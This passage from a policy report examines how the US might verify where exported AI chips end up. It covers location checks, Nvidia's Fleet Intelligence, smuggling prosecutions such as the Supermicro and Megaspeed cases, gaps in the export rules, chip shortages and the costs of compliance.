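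Chips also tend to disappear in whole servers. An inspector learns hardly more from checking all eight chips in a server than from checking one, so the 59 checks should be of 59 different servers. The Malaysian site from the earlier example has only 125 servers, so fewer checks are enough because the sample is a large part of the whole. If six servers are missing, the inspector needs to check 49. That is still two-fifths of the servers, so sampling saves much less work at a small site than at a large one.

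The formula also holds only if the inspector can recognise a genuine chip. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men connected with the server maker Supermicro had helped to stage non-working replicas with copied labels for an inspection. Checking serial-number stickers would not expose such replicas, however large the sample. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using serial numbers only as a first screen and confirming them with a cryptographic test of the running chip. The inspection then depends on the same secret key as the signal method, although the inspector can see which machine is responding.

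They also suggest having owners send chips to inspectors, rather than sending inspectors to the chips. BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. The short deadline would make it hard to fetch a chip from another country. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so the disruption would be small, but embassies would need secure storage and staff who could spot a substitute.

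Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared a similar range of methods in a study for CSET. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only delay-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interview with Feldgoise).

| Method | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | CSET's assessment, according to Tavenner | Main weakness |
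|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based signal | High | Meets all four tests | Cannot see chips in transit or storage |
| On-site inspection | High | Meets all four tests | Labour, travel and staged equipment |
| Return of randomly chosen chips | High | Not secure enough | Substituted chips |
| Video inspection | Medium | Not secure enough | Staged or synthetic footage |

The two teams disagree most about returned chips. CSET's stricter view seems safer until someone has tried the method, because the owner chooses what to send back. A cryptographic test on arrival would reduce the disagreement.

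The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. A simulation can't establish how often real smugglers would defeat a check, but the result is unlikely to depend on one convenient assumption. It also fits the basic economics, since using a landmark to check another thousand chips costs almost nothing, unlike inspecting them in person. CSET's *Export Controls* page recommends a delay-based system with a small number of physical inspections. Inspectors could visit chips that have stopped responding, along with a random few that are responding normally, to test whether the signals can be trusted.

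### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that does part of this. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for customers to monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia acknowledged to Reuters that the software could reveal which country a chip is in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software combines reports from the servers with communication delays.

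On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which it said already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It also said it would continue its own checks at customers' sites. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free and expects the new measures to affect Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore especially. Tom's Hardware had reported earlier, in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

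This is the largest known use of location software on AI chips, though 100,000 is a small fraction of the millions that Nvidia has sold. The requirement applies only to neoclouds, so it does not cover chips that go missing at a distributor or reseller before a neocloud installs them, or servers that a manufacturer or university buys for its own use. The customer verifies the location and shows BIS the result in an audit, which is weaker than a system that alerts BIS when a chip stops responding.

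An auditor's trust in the result should depend on who controls the measurement. If the customer's own server reports the country name, the result is little better than a signed statement from the customer. A delay measured by Nvidia's servers, with an answer signed inside the chip, is much stronger evidence. Avellar and Grunewald say that Nvidia is working on this stronger kind of check, with its own servers as landmarks, and that it will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Older chips such as the H200, which most foreign buyers have had the longest, could therefore be harder to check.

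### "Potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association was right in March 2026 that the bill's tracking mandates were new and untested. Delay measurement was an established technique, but nobody had tested its new use in policing AI chips in a large public trial. The association also called the mandates "potentially infeasible", an objection that has become less convincing since.

Representative Bill Foster's account is the best-known evidence against it. Foster, a physicist before entering Congress, told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Foster did not ask why the company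 had not done so voluntarily. On its own, the account is hearsay from a cosponsor of the bill.

Nvidia's later conduct supports it, however. In October the company would not say whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, and said instead that governments and the media had found only insignificant diversion. By the end of November it was requiring foreign neoclouds to run the same software to help combat smuggling and diversion. Companies do not normally require customers to run software that cannot work. Nvidia's chief executive was preparing to face a Senate committee at the time, so political pressure probably explains the timing of the change, but Nvidia could not have developed the software in six weeks.

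The association would have a better case if it argued about the standard of proof. A check that gives the right country for most honest customers is achievable. Avellar and Grunewald think it could be in place in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows two to four years. A check that resists a skilled attacker with the chip on a laboratory bench would be harder to build and may need new hardware. The June amendment would require only techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law, which is much less than the association's wording implied.

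Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* argues that a chip's location means little without context, because a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a valid objection to relying on location alone, but it doesn't show that the location is impossible to establish.

### Backdoors and kill switches

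Nvidia's public slogan against such mandates was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It reflects a serious objection in computer security. A chip that must respond to outside servers needs extra firmware, a protected key and an open path through the data centre's firewall, and a flaw in any of them could give an attacker a way in. Attackers would have good reason to look for such a flaw, because the same one might exist in every chip of that model.

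The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page in favour of the bill, replies that the act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". The act doesn't require them, but it doesn't forbid them either. The lack of a requirement answers the claim that the bill orders a kill switch, but not the worry about flaws, because a location check can have a security hole even if it can't turn the chip off.

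The risk a location check adds depends on its design. A narrow check reveals the chip's identity and how long it takes to respond, and needs no access to the customer's data or models. Brass and Aarne describe their version as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about their chips without letting anyone monitor them unilaterally. If the owner started each check and let the server contact only a short list of landmarks, the added risk would be small, though not zero.

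Critics are also right that it is a short step from checking a chip's location to disabling the chip. The unsigned design document suggests that chips might eventually slow down or switch off after failed checks, once the system has proved accurate and secure. Brass and Aarne discuss similar locks. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. A foreign government that reads these proposals has some reason to see location checks as a first step towards stricter controls, and Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors.

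The false-alarm evidence is a strong argument against automatically locking chips that fail a location check. If even a tenth of honest chips fail a strict test, let alone half, an automatic lock would shut down far more legitimate chips than smuggled ones. An honest operator loses an hour or so when a failed check leads to a phone call, but could lose the customer if it stops 1,000 chips in the middle of a training run.

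Buyers' reactions are harder to judge from engineering evidence. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in Marketplace's *Why the US location track AI chips* (2025) that compulsory tracking could backfire if the aim is to keep American AI ahead. Feldgoise of CSET replies in the same piece that trackers could deter smugglers. Both effects are plausible, and a buyer in the Gulf may care more about who can change the firmware later than about what it does. Nvidia could reduce that concern by publishing the protocol and letting outside engineers examine the code, which would also be the quickest way to find out how well the keys are protected.

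## Enforcement records on smuggling and on gaps in the rules

Location checks are worthwhile only if many chips are being diverted. Nvidia long denied that this was happening. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. Court cases and press investigations also indicate smuggling, but they give only a rough idea of its scale.

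### Charges and convictions

The best established of the main cases is the one in Texas, because Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors charged two other men in a related scheme. They allege that workers at American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand before the chips left the country.

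The other large cases were allegations when the authorities announced them:

- In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers were worth about $390 million and went on to Malaysia.
- In August 2025 US prosecutors in California charged two people with sending H100s and RTX 4090 gaming cards towards China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia.
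- In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with exporting 400 A100s. They said agents had stopped two further shipments, of ten computers containing H100s and of 50 separate H200s.
- In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two other men. They did not charge the company.

The Supermicro indictment is by far the largest. It alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from 2024 on, and that the defendants used it as a front for buyers in China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The non-working replicas were allegedly meant to satisfy inspectors after the real servers had gone.

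Most of these figures are in dollars. An eight-chip server cost very roughly $400,000 in this period, or $50,000 a chip, so $510 million would be about 1,275 servers and 10,000 chips. The count could easily be a third higher or lower, because prices varied with the model and with how badly the buyer needed it.

### What officials allege about Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026) relays CNN's finding that the company grew in three years from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business into one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips. Such growth is a reason to scrutinize a customer, but many honest companies also grew quickly in the AI boom.

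Commerce began looking into the Megaspeed case in 2024. Commerce and the Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint statement on 17 November, saying they wanted to correct inaccurate information. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026), the statement confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations.

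Accounts differ on why Commerce stopped its own inquiry. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the halt followed the lawyer's intervention. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause to a Justice Department request, a more ordinary reason because civil investigators often step aside for criminal ones. Both accounts could be true, and Commerce's correspondence would show which event prompted the pause. As of 11 November, EconoTimes had found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia.

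On 23 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to put Megaspeed and six other entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods. The filing, quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), cites a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion. That standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction, so BIS could have acted on suspicion well before the third year of its interest in Megaspeed.

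The allegations became more specific in December. *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried in The Straits Times, reports that nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips ended up at three companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui that had ties to Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. At eight chips per server, that would be about 3,200 chips. If each had the total processing performance (TPP) of an H200, their combined TPP would be about 50 million, four times the amount BIS now treats as significant when a data centre rents it to Chinese companies. The buyers' ties to Huang do not by themselves prove that the servers came through Megaspeed.

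Prosecutors now allege that Megaspeed and its Chinese customers used an elaborate scheme to evade the controls and obtain restricted technology, Chastain (2026) reported on 8 December in *DOJ Targets Alleged NVIDIA Chip Pipeline to China Involving Megaspeed*. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing throughout.

### What Nvidia and China deny, and what Huang told the Senate

Nvidia also denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang's testimony covered what the company knew about its customer.

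The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports Huang as saying that, "regretfully", he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, which sell to data centres and cloud companies. He said the leak was at "our customers' customers' customer", and that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and had never knowingly diverted anything.

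Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. When Nvidia staff visited to check on shipments, Megaspeed would not let them look inside some of the boxes. The refusal was suspicious, though the boxes themselves were not, because servers often stay boxed for weeks or months before installation. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said he first learned in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Teter had contradicted him in separate testimony the day before.

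The dates matter because export law treats a seller that ships to a customer it has no reason to suspect very differently from one that keeps shipping after a warning. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters that would show what Commerce told Nvidia about Megaspeed, and when. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that the committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, and that senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing members of Nvidia's board.

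In her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to the public and to investors (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The testimony doesn't establish that he lied, but it does establish that Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. The dispute is now about the scale of the smuggling and who should have noticed it.

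### How many chips

The usual starting point is *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is thin, and much of it came from journalists. For example, the technology news site The Information had reported on eight smuggling networks that had each handled deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 a chip, eight $100 million deals come to only 16,000 chips, so the median depends heavily on how much trade the reporters missed.

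In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, from sales contracts, company filings and people in the trade, that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. At the same rough price, that is 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year if the trade continued at that pace. Because the $1 billion is a minimum, this rate is consistent with Grunewald and Fist's median.

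The court cases add up to $1.06 billion, or about 21,000 chips over roughly a year and a half: $160 million in Texas, $390 million in Singapore and the $510 million that prosecutors trace to China in the Supermicro case. Even if every allegation is true and all the Singapore servers went to China, that is 15 per cent of the median estimate for 2024 alone.

Prosecutions are likely to undercount smuggling. Investigators must first find a scheme, and prosecutors then charge only the shipments they can prove, which may be a small part of the business. Prosecutors must also show that the defendant broke the rules wilfully. Many of the people involved live in China or in countries that will not extradite them for breaking a US trade rule, so cases against them may stay sealed for years or never begin. Charges also come late. Those in the Supermicro case came ten months after the shipments they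 describe in most detail.

Estimates based on market tips can be too high or too low. A broker in Shenzhen who offers 500 H200s may have none and hope to find them once a buyer pays, and three brokers may offer the same 500. Some of the Nvidia chips on sale in China also arrived legally, either before the controls or as models Nvidia designed to comply with them. Estimates can be too low because a network that supplies one large customer has no need to advertise, so a reporter who tours the electronics markets won't find it.

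Chinese purchasing records are better evidence than brokers' offers, because a public buyer has to say what it is buying. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) uses such records. They can confirm that a restricted customer obtained chips, but they seldom show how the chips reached that customer, and private companies don't have to publish their purchasing records.

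The bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range now looks too low. If the Supermicro indictment is right, a single network moved about 10,000 chips in a few weeks of 2025. An estimate of tens of thousands of smuggled chips a year seems safe, and more than 100,000 seems plausible, but nobody can say with confidence whether smuggling has grown since.

### Chinese-owned companies outside China

Smuggling may not have been the main way Chinese companies gained access to restricted chips. The October 2023 controls required a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was.

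The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 rewrote that part of the regulations and required a licence for almost the whole world, which made a special rule for Chinese subsidiaries largely redundant. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new rule, but it did not restore the old wording. A seller could argue that the only licence requirement in the regulations for a sale in Malaysia was the worldwide one, which BIS had said it would not enforce. BIS could answer that it had given up only the new restrictions. Morrison Foerster describes a "lack of clarity" after the announcement about which parts of the rule still applied.

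By one estimate, sellers may have shipped hundreds of thousands of chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad in this period. The figure is hard to check because a sale made without a licence application does not appear in BIS's licensing files. If it is roughly right, a drafting problem let through as many chips as smugglers move in a year or more. It would also be hard to take action over those sales now. To convict a seller, prosecutors would have to prove that it knew its conduct was unlawful, and the seller would have a good defence because officials had said nothing for a year.

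BIS addressed the doubt on 31 May 2026, in guidance confirming that sellers still needed a licence to supply such companies. The guidance came more than a year after the problem arose. It explains how BIS reads its rules but does not change them.

The regulation itself changed in November. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that covers large rentals to Chinese companies, BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion rule. It describes the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies as one that applies "at present", so it treats the duty as old law. The rule also does several things beyond its limits on rentals and its licence requirement for five countries:

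- Data centres, chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them indirectly.
- The commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.
- Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system.
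- Chip designers in places that need a licence have fewer ways to show a factory that their chips are not controlled AI chips.
- A foreign manufacturer cannot escape the rentals control by building a small amount of controlled American content into its own product.

The provision on chip factories addresses how a Chinese company could get chips without smuggling Nvidia's products, by having its own design made in Taiwan through an intermediary. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo matched one in a Huawei processor. Sophgo denied any link to Huawei.

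BIS will review case by case any applications from data centres that serve Chinese companies, with no presumption of denial. The rule's strictness will therefore depend on decisions that BIS has not yet made.

A similar gap remains for companies on the Entity List. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies, but it suspended the change that November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Listing Megaspeed therefore does not automatically cover a subsidiary that BIS has not named. The five-country requirement fills much of that gap for AI chips, since a new affiliate in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand now needs a licence anyway. An affiliate in the Philippines might not need one unless its ultimate parent was in China.

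### The agency that has to check

BIS has a small budget and staff for this work. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal 2025 and about $235 million for fiscal 2026, and that money also covers its work on every other controlled product, from machine tools to night-vision equipment. The servers in the Supermicro case were worth more than ten times the 2026 budget. In the mid-2020s the agency had a little under 600 staff, and about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, who visit foreign buyers and check that goods are where they should be. Only one of those officers covered Southeast Asia and Australasia.

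That officer's region includes Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, four of the five countries that BIS now singles out for their risk of diversion. An officer who did nothing but inspect one data centre a week would see about 50 a year. Under the November rule, BIS also has to process licences for sales to five countries that previously needed few, and work out which data centres have Chinese-owned customers above the threshold. More money would help, but the Megaspeed case suggests that staff numbers are only part of the problem, since BIS was watching the company in 2024 and did not list it until November 2026.

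The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people outside BIS for reporting export violations. Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it in April 2025. If a whistleblower's information led to more than $1 million in fines, BIS would use the fines to pay that person 10 to 30 per cent of the total. The bill would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation by their employers. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, agreed to pay BIS about $95 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Under the bill, a whistleblower in a case like that could receive between about $9.5 million and $28.5 million.

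Somebody always knows about a diversion, whether it is the warehouse worker who changes the labels, the accountant who sees a payment from Hong Kong or the engineer who notices that a rack is full of dummies. A reward of that size would tempt many of them, at little cost to the taxpayer. But awards depend on the fines that BIS collects. A tip about Cadence would have paid well, but shell companies are common in this trade, and a tip about one with an empty bank account would pay nothing. The scheme would probably work best against large American suppliers that ignore signs of diversion, and greater caution by those companies would also do the most to prevent other diversions.

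### Which bill would have caught which case

If the allegations are true, the conduct in all of these smuggling cases was already illegal. The bills could have added a better chance of detecting it. The table assumes that each system was working at the time and covered the chips in question.

| Case | Standing | Location checks | Remote access rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | Guilty plea | Only if they also covered chips sold inside the United States | No |
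| Gaming cards, California | Charges | No, because the drafts leave out chips not meant for data centres | No |
| A100s and H100s, Florida | Charges | Only if they also covered chips sold inside the United States | No |
| Servers sent through Singapore | Charges | Yes | No |
| Supermicro | Charges | Yes, by signal; an inspection might have missed the replicas | No |
| Servers found at three companies in China | Press investigation | Yes, if exporters had declared another destination | No |
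| Any Megaspeed chips used by Chinese customers from Southeast Asia | Allegation | No, because the chips would be in the right place | Yes |
| Sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad | Legality disputed | No | Only if people elsewhere used the chips over a network |

Location checks work best against the schemes that moved the most hardware, in which a buyer in Southeast Asia took delivery and sent the servers on. They are much less effective against smugglers who buy chips inside the United States. The Chip Security Act's requirement applies to exports, and a dealer in Texas who tells Nvidia's distributor that the chips are for Houston is not declaring an export. BIS would therefore have no reason to expect such a chip to respond to a location check. A register of every advanced chip, including those sold at home, would close that gap, but American companies with no foreign business would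 then have to account for their hardware too.

Megaspeed's unopened boxes are a harder case for the Chip Security Act, because a boxed server cannot respond to a signal and the company turned the inspectors away. A refusal to open a box is not quite the credible information that would have triggered a report under the original act. It could count as a failed check under the June 2026 amendment, but Nvidia would have had to report it only if Commerce had chosen to require reports. Otherwise, Nvidia's lawyers could have stopped sales to Megaspeed, as Huang says they did, with no duty under the act to tell BIS why.

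## Market evidence on chip supply and data centre costs

A chip that goes to China, legally or through smugglers, harms American buyers only if they are short of chips themselves. The sponsors of the GAIN AI Act said there was a shortage, which Nvidia denied. A shortage would also reduce the bills' cost to Nvidia, because a company with more orders than it can fill loses little when the government rules out one group of customers.

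### Are American buyers short of chips?

Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* traces part of the autumn 2025 alarm over waiting lists to Jensen Huang, who had told investors "the buzz is, everything is sold out". Nvidia later distinguished cloud rentals from its own chip sales. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, argued that a wait of several months might be normal for advanced chips.

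People at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, disagreed about whether chips were in short supply. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, called the act "a solution searching for a problem" in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*. He cited Nvidia's denial and a July 2025 remark by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. Gregory Allen, also of CSIS, told Transformer that since 2022 Nvidia had had many more willing buyers than TSMC could make chips for. Any chips sold to China, he said, would therefore have come at the expense of customers elsewhere, especially in the United States.

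Kratsios's forecast has aged badly. On 7 September 2026 an hour on an H100 cost $3.28, up 22 per cent from $2.69 a month earlier. The figures come from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, by way of a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. An H200 cost $4.56 and a B200 $6.75. The H100 came out in 2022, and older chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. Dividing each price by the chip's total processing performance (TPP), in thousands, shows how unusual the September prices were:

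- H100: $3.28 ÷ 15.8 ≈ 21 cents
- B200: $6.75 ÷ 36 ≈ 19 cents

Customers were paying about 11 per cent more for each unit of processing power on the older chip. Some of them have small jobs that would leave much of a B200 idle, but 정 attributes the demand to companies that could not get enough Blackwell chips or enough of the next generation, Rubin. Nebius, a neocloud, then raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chip models by 17 to 21 per cent from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

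H100 rental prices are noisy. In mid-October, an index of neocloud transactions put the price at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price, based on only 36 listings, was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Whether prices appear to rise or fall over a few weeks probably depends on which index is used.

Nvidia's distinction between renting and buying matters because high rents show a shortage of *running* chips. That shortage may mean new chips are hard to buy, but a lack of electricity could cause it on its own. Even if new chips were easy to buy, a neocloud could buy more and undercut Nebius only if it also had a building with enough power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that his problem was a lack of powered buildings to plug chips into, and that he had chips sitting in storage.

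Evidence from further up the supply chain points more directly to the chips. Micron said in December 2025 that it had sold all its 2026 output of high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix had said much the same in October. TSMC joins that memory to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, described capacity for AI chips as very tight that autumn. A year later Nvidia was still reserving parts far ahead. Its supply commitments had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing of 17 November. Nvidia's cost of sales that quarter was about $29 billion, so the commitments would cover more than three years at that rate. Nvidia would have little reason to commit so much money if it could get parts when it needed them.

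The shortage looks real in 2026, though electricity is part of it. Nvidia may still be right in the narrow sense that it never diverted a chip from an American customer to a Chinese one. Outsiders can't check this because Nvidia doesn't publish delivery times by customer.

The shortage also affects some American buyers in a way the GAIN AI Act would not have fixed. The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposed the act, argues in *The GAIN AI Act in Context* that start-ups and universities can't get chips mainly because they can't afford them. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2026. A right of first refusal would have moved a university up the queue, but it would still have had to pay the market price.

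### When a ban on one chip makes room for another

Nvidia wrote in 2025 that "selling H20 has no impact on our ability to supply other Nvidia products". Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, replied in Transformer's article that the same factories make H20 and Blackwell chips, so Nvidia could make more Blackwell chips for Americans instead. Who is right depends on the chip and on what is limiting production.

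The H200 and the B200 suit McGrail's argument well, because TSMC makes both on closely related production lines and both use the same generation of memory. A B200 contains two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the H200's single piece, so giving up 100,000 H200s would free enough silicon for about 50,000 B200s. It would also free 14.1 million gigabytes of memory, enough for about 78,000 B200s at 180 gigabytes each. Silicon is the tighter limit, so Nvidia could make about 50,000 B200s. Their combined TPP would be 1.8 billion, against 1.58 billion for the H200s, so American buyers would gain slightly more computing power than Chinese buyers lost.

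The exchange doesn't work for chips that already exist, because finished H20s can't be turned into B200s and few American companies want H20s. It also works poorly for faulty silicon. Chipmakers often switch off the damaged parts of a chip and sell the rest as a weaker model, and an H20 made that way doesn't reduce the supply for other buyers. New chips take months to make, so a ban imposed in December would not put more chips in American data centres until well into the following year.

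The sponsors' argument is weakest for Rubin. TSMC makes Rubin processors on a newer process than the H200's, so the lines that make H200 silicon can't simply switch to Rubin. Rubin also uses a newer generation of memory. Some packaging equipment and some of the memory makers' factory space could switch to Rubin production, but that takes time and money. As American customers shift to Rubin, H200 exports will compete less with the chips they want to buy, which will strengthen Nvidia's argument.

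H200 sales to China can hardly have lengthened other buyers' waits for chips by more than a day or so, because the quantities were small. In August 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that H200 sales to Chinese customers had made up less than 1 per cent of the quarter's $89 billion data-centre revenue, according to ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). That is less than a day's sales. The same report says ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, each received about 10,000 H200s. Those 20,000 chips used enough silicon for about 10,000 B200s.

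They can't have affected prices much either. If 1 per cent more supply lowered rents by 1 per cent, an H100 would have cost about 3 cents an hour less in September, when the price had moved by 59 cents in a month.

But the United States had approved far more than Nvidia shipped, up to 100,000 H200s for each Chinese company. If ten companies bought their full allowance at $40,000 a chip, they would spend $40 billion, more than a third of Nvidia's data-centre sales for the quarter to October and enough to affect American buyers noticeably. A ban would therefore barely lower American chip prices if sales to China would otherwise stay at their December 2026 level, but it might lower them quite a lot compared with a policy that let China buy freely. The 25 per cent tariff hardly affects American data centres because their chips are exempt.

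### What a delay costs and what a check costs

Selling a chip to a data centre in Ohio needs no export licence, so licensing delays first affect foreign operators and American cloud companies that build abroad. Howell argued that paperwork under the GAIN AI Act could also slow deliveries to American customers, but he did not say by how much. A long delay seems unlikely, since a seller with an American buyer could ship without waiting for a licence.

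*Illustration.* An operator buys 10,000 chips at $40,000 each, for $400 million, and writes them off evenly over four years. Each year of the chips' life costs $100 million, so a 30-day delay idles

$100 million × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ $8.2 million

of capital, or about 2 per cent of the purchase. Each day costs about $27 a chip.

The illustration assumes that location checks cost $10 to $200 a chip each year, though neither end of the range is a measured cost. The low end is close to the cost of a signal system. Avellar and Grunewald's upper figure for a worldwide network of landmarks is $12.5 million a year, or $12.50 a chip if the network checks a million chips. The high end assumes four inspections a year, at $50,000 each, of a site with only 1,000 chips.

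| Item | Per chip | 10,000 chips | Share of purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day delay | $822 | $8.2 million | 2.1% |
| 90-day delay | $2,466 | $24.7 million | 6.2% |
| Checks at $10 a year, for four years | $40 | $0.4 million | 0.1% |
| Checks at $200 a year, for four years | $800 | $8 million | 2.0% |

On these assumptions, even expensive checks over a chip's whole life cost about as much as a one-month wait for a licence. A check would therefore pay for itself if it led BIS to approve a sale a month sooner. The table includes 90 days because BIS's regulations set that as the limit for deciding an application, not counting time the agency spends waiting for information.

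The delay figures could be too low, because an H200 rented out around the clock at September's price would have earned about $3,300 in 30 days, four times the write-off. The operator would not lose all of that, since it would save electricity and could run the chip for an extra month at the end of its life, when rents will probably be lower. The figures could also be too high, because a licence causes no delay if it arrives while the building is still going up or the order is still in Nvidia's queue. In a shortage, the operator may wait longer for the chips than for the licence. If the chips are ready before the licence, whether the buyer or the seller has money tied up in them depends on the contract.

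The Congressional Budget Office concluded that the Chip Security Act's mandates on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold above which federal law treats such a mandate as large. But it left out the location checks whenever they are a condition of an export licence. Nobody has a right to a licence, so the office does not count its conditions as a mandate. It counted only the duty of companies without licences to give Commerce information on request, and it expected them to have that information already. The estimate is therefore almost no guide to what an inspection or a signal system would cost an exporter.

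### Checking cloud customers and losing them

The Congressional Budget Office reached a different result for an earlier remote access bill. In *H.R. 8152, Remote Access Security Act* (2024), it estimated that the bill would cost the government $8 million over about five years, but expected the mandate's cost to private companies to exceed the threshold, which was then $200 million a year. The cost to companies could be much higher than that threshold. This result isn't directly comparable with the one for the Chip Security Act, because the earlier bill would have put new duties on business that companies could already do without a licence.

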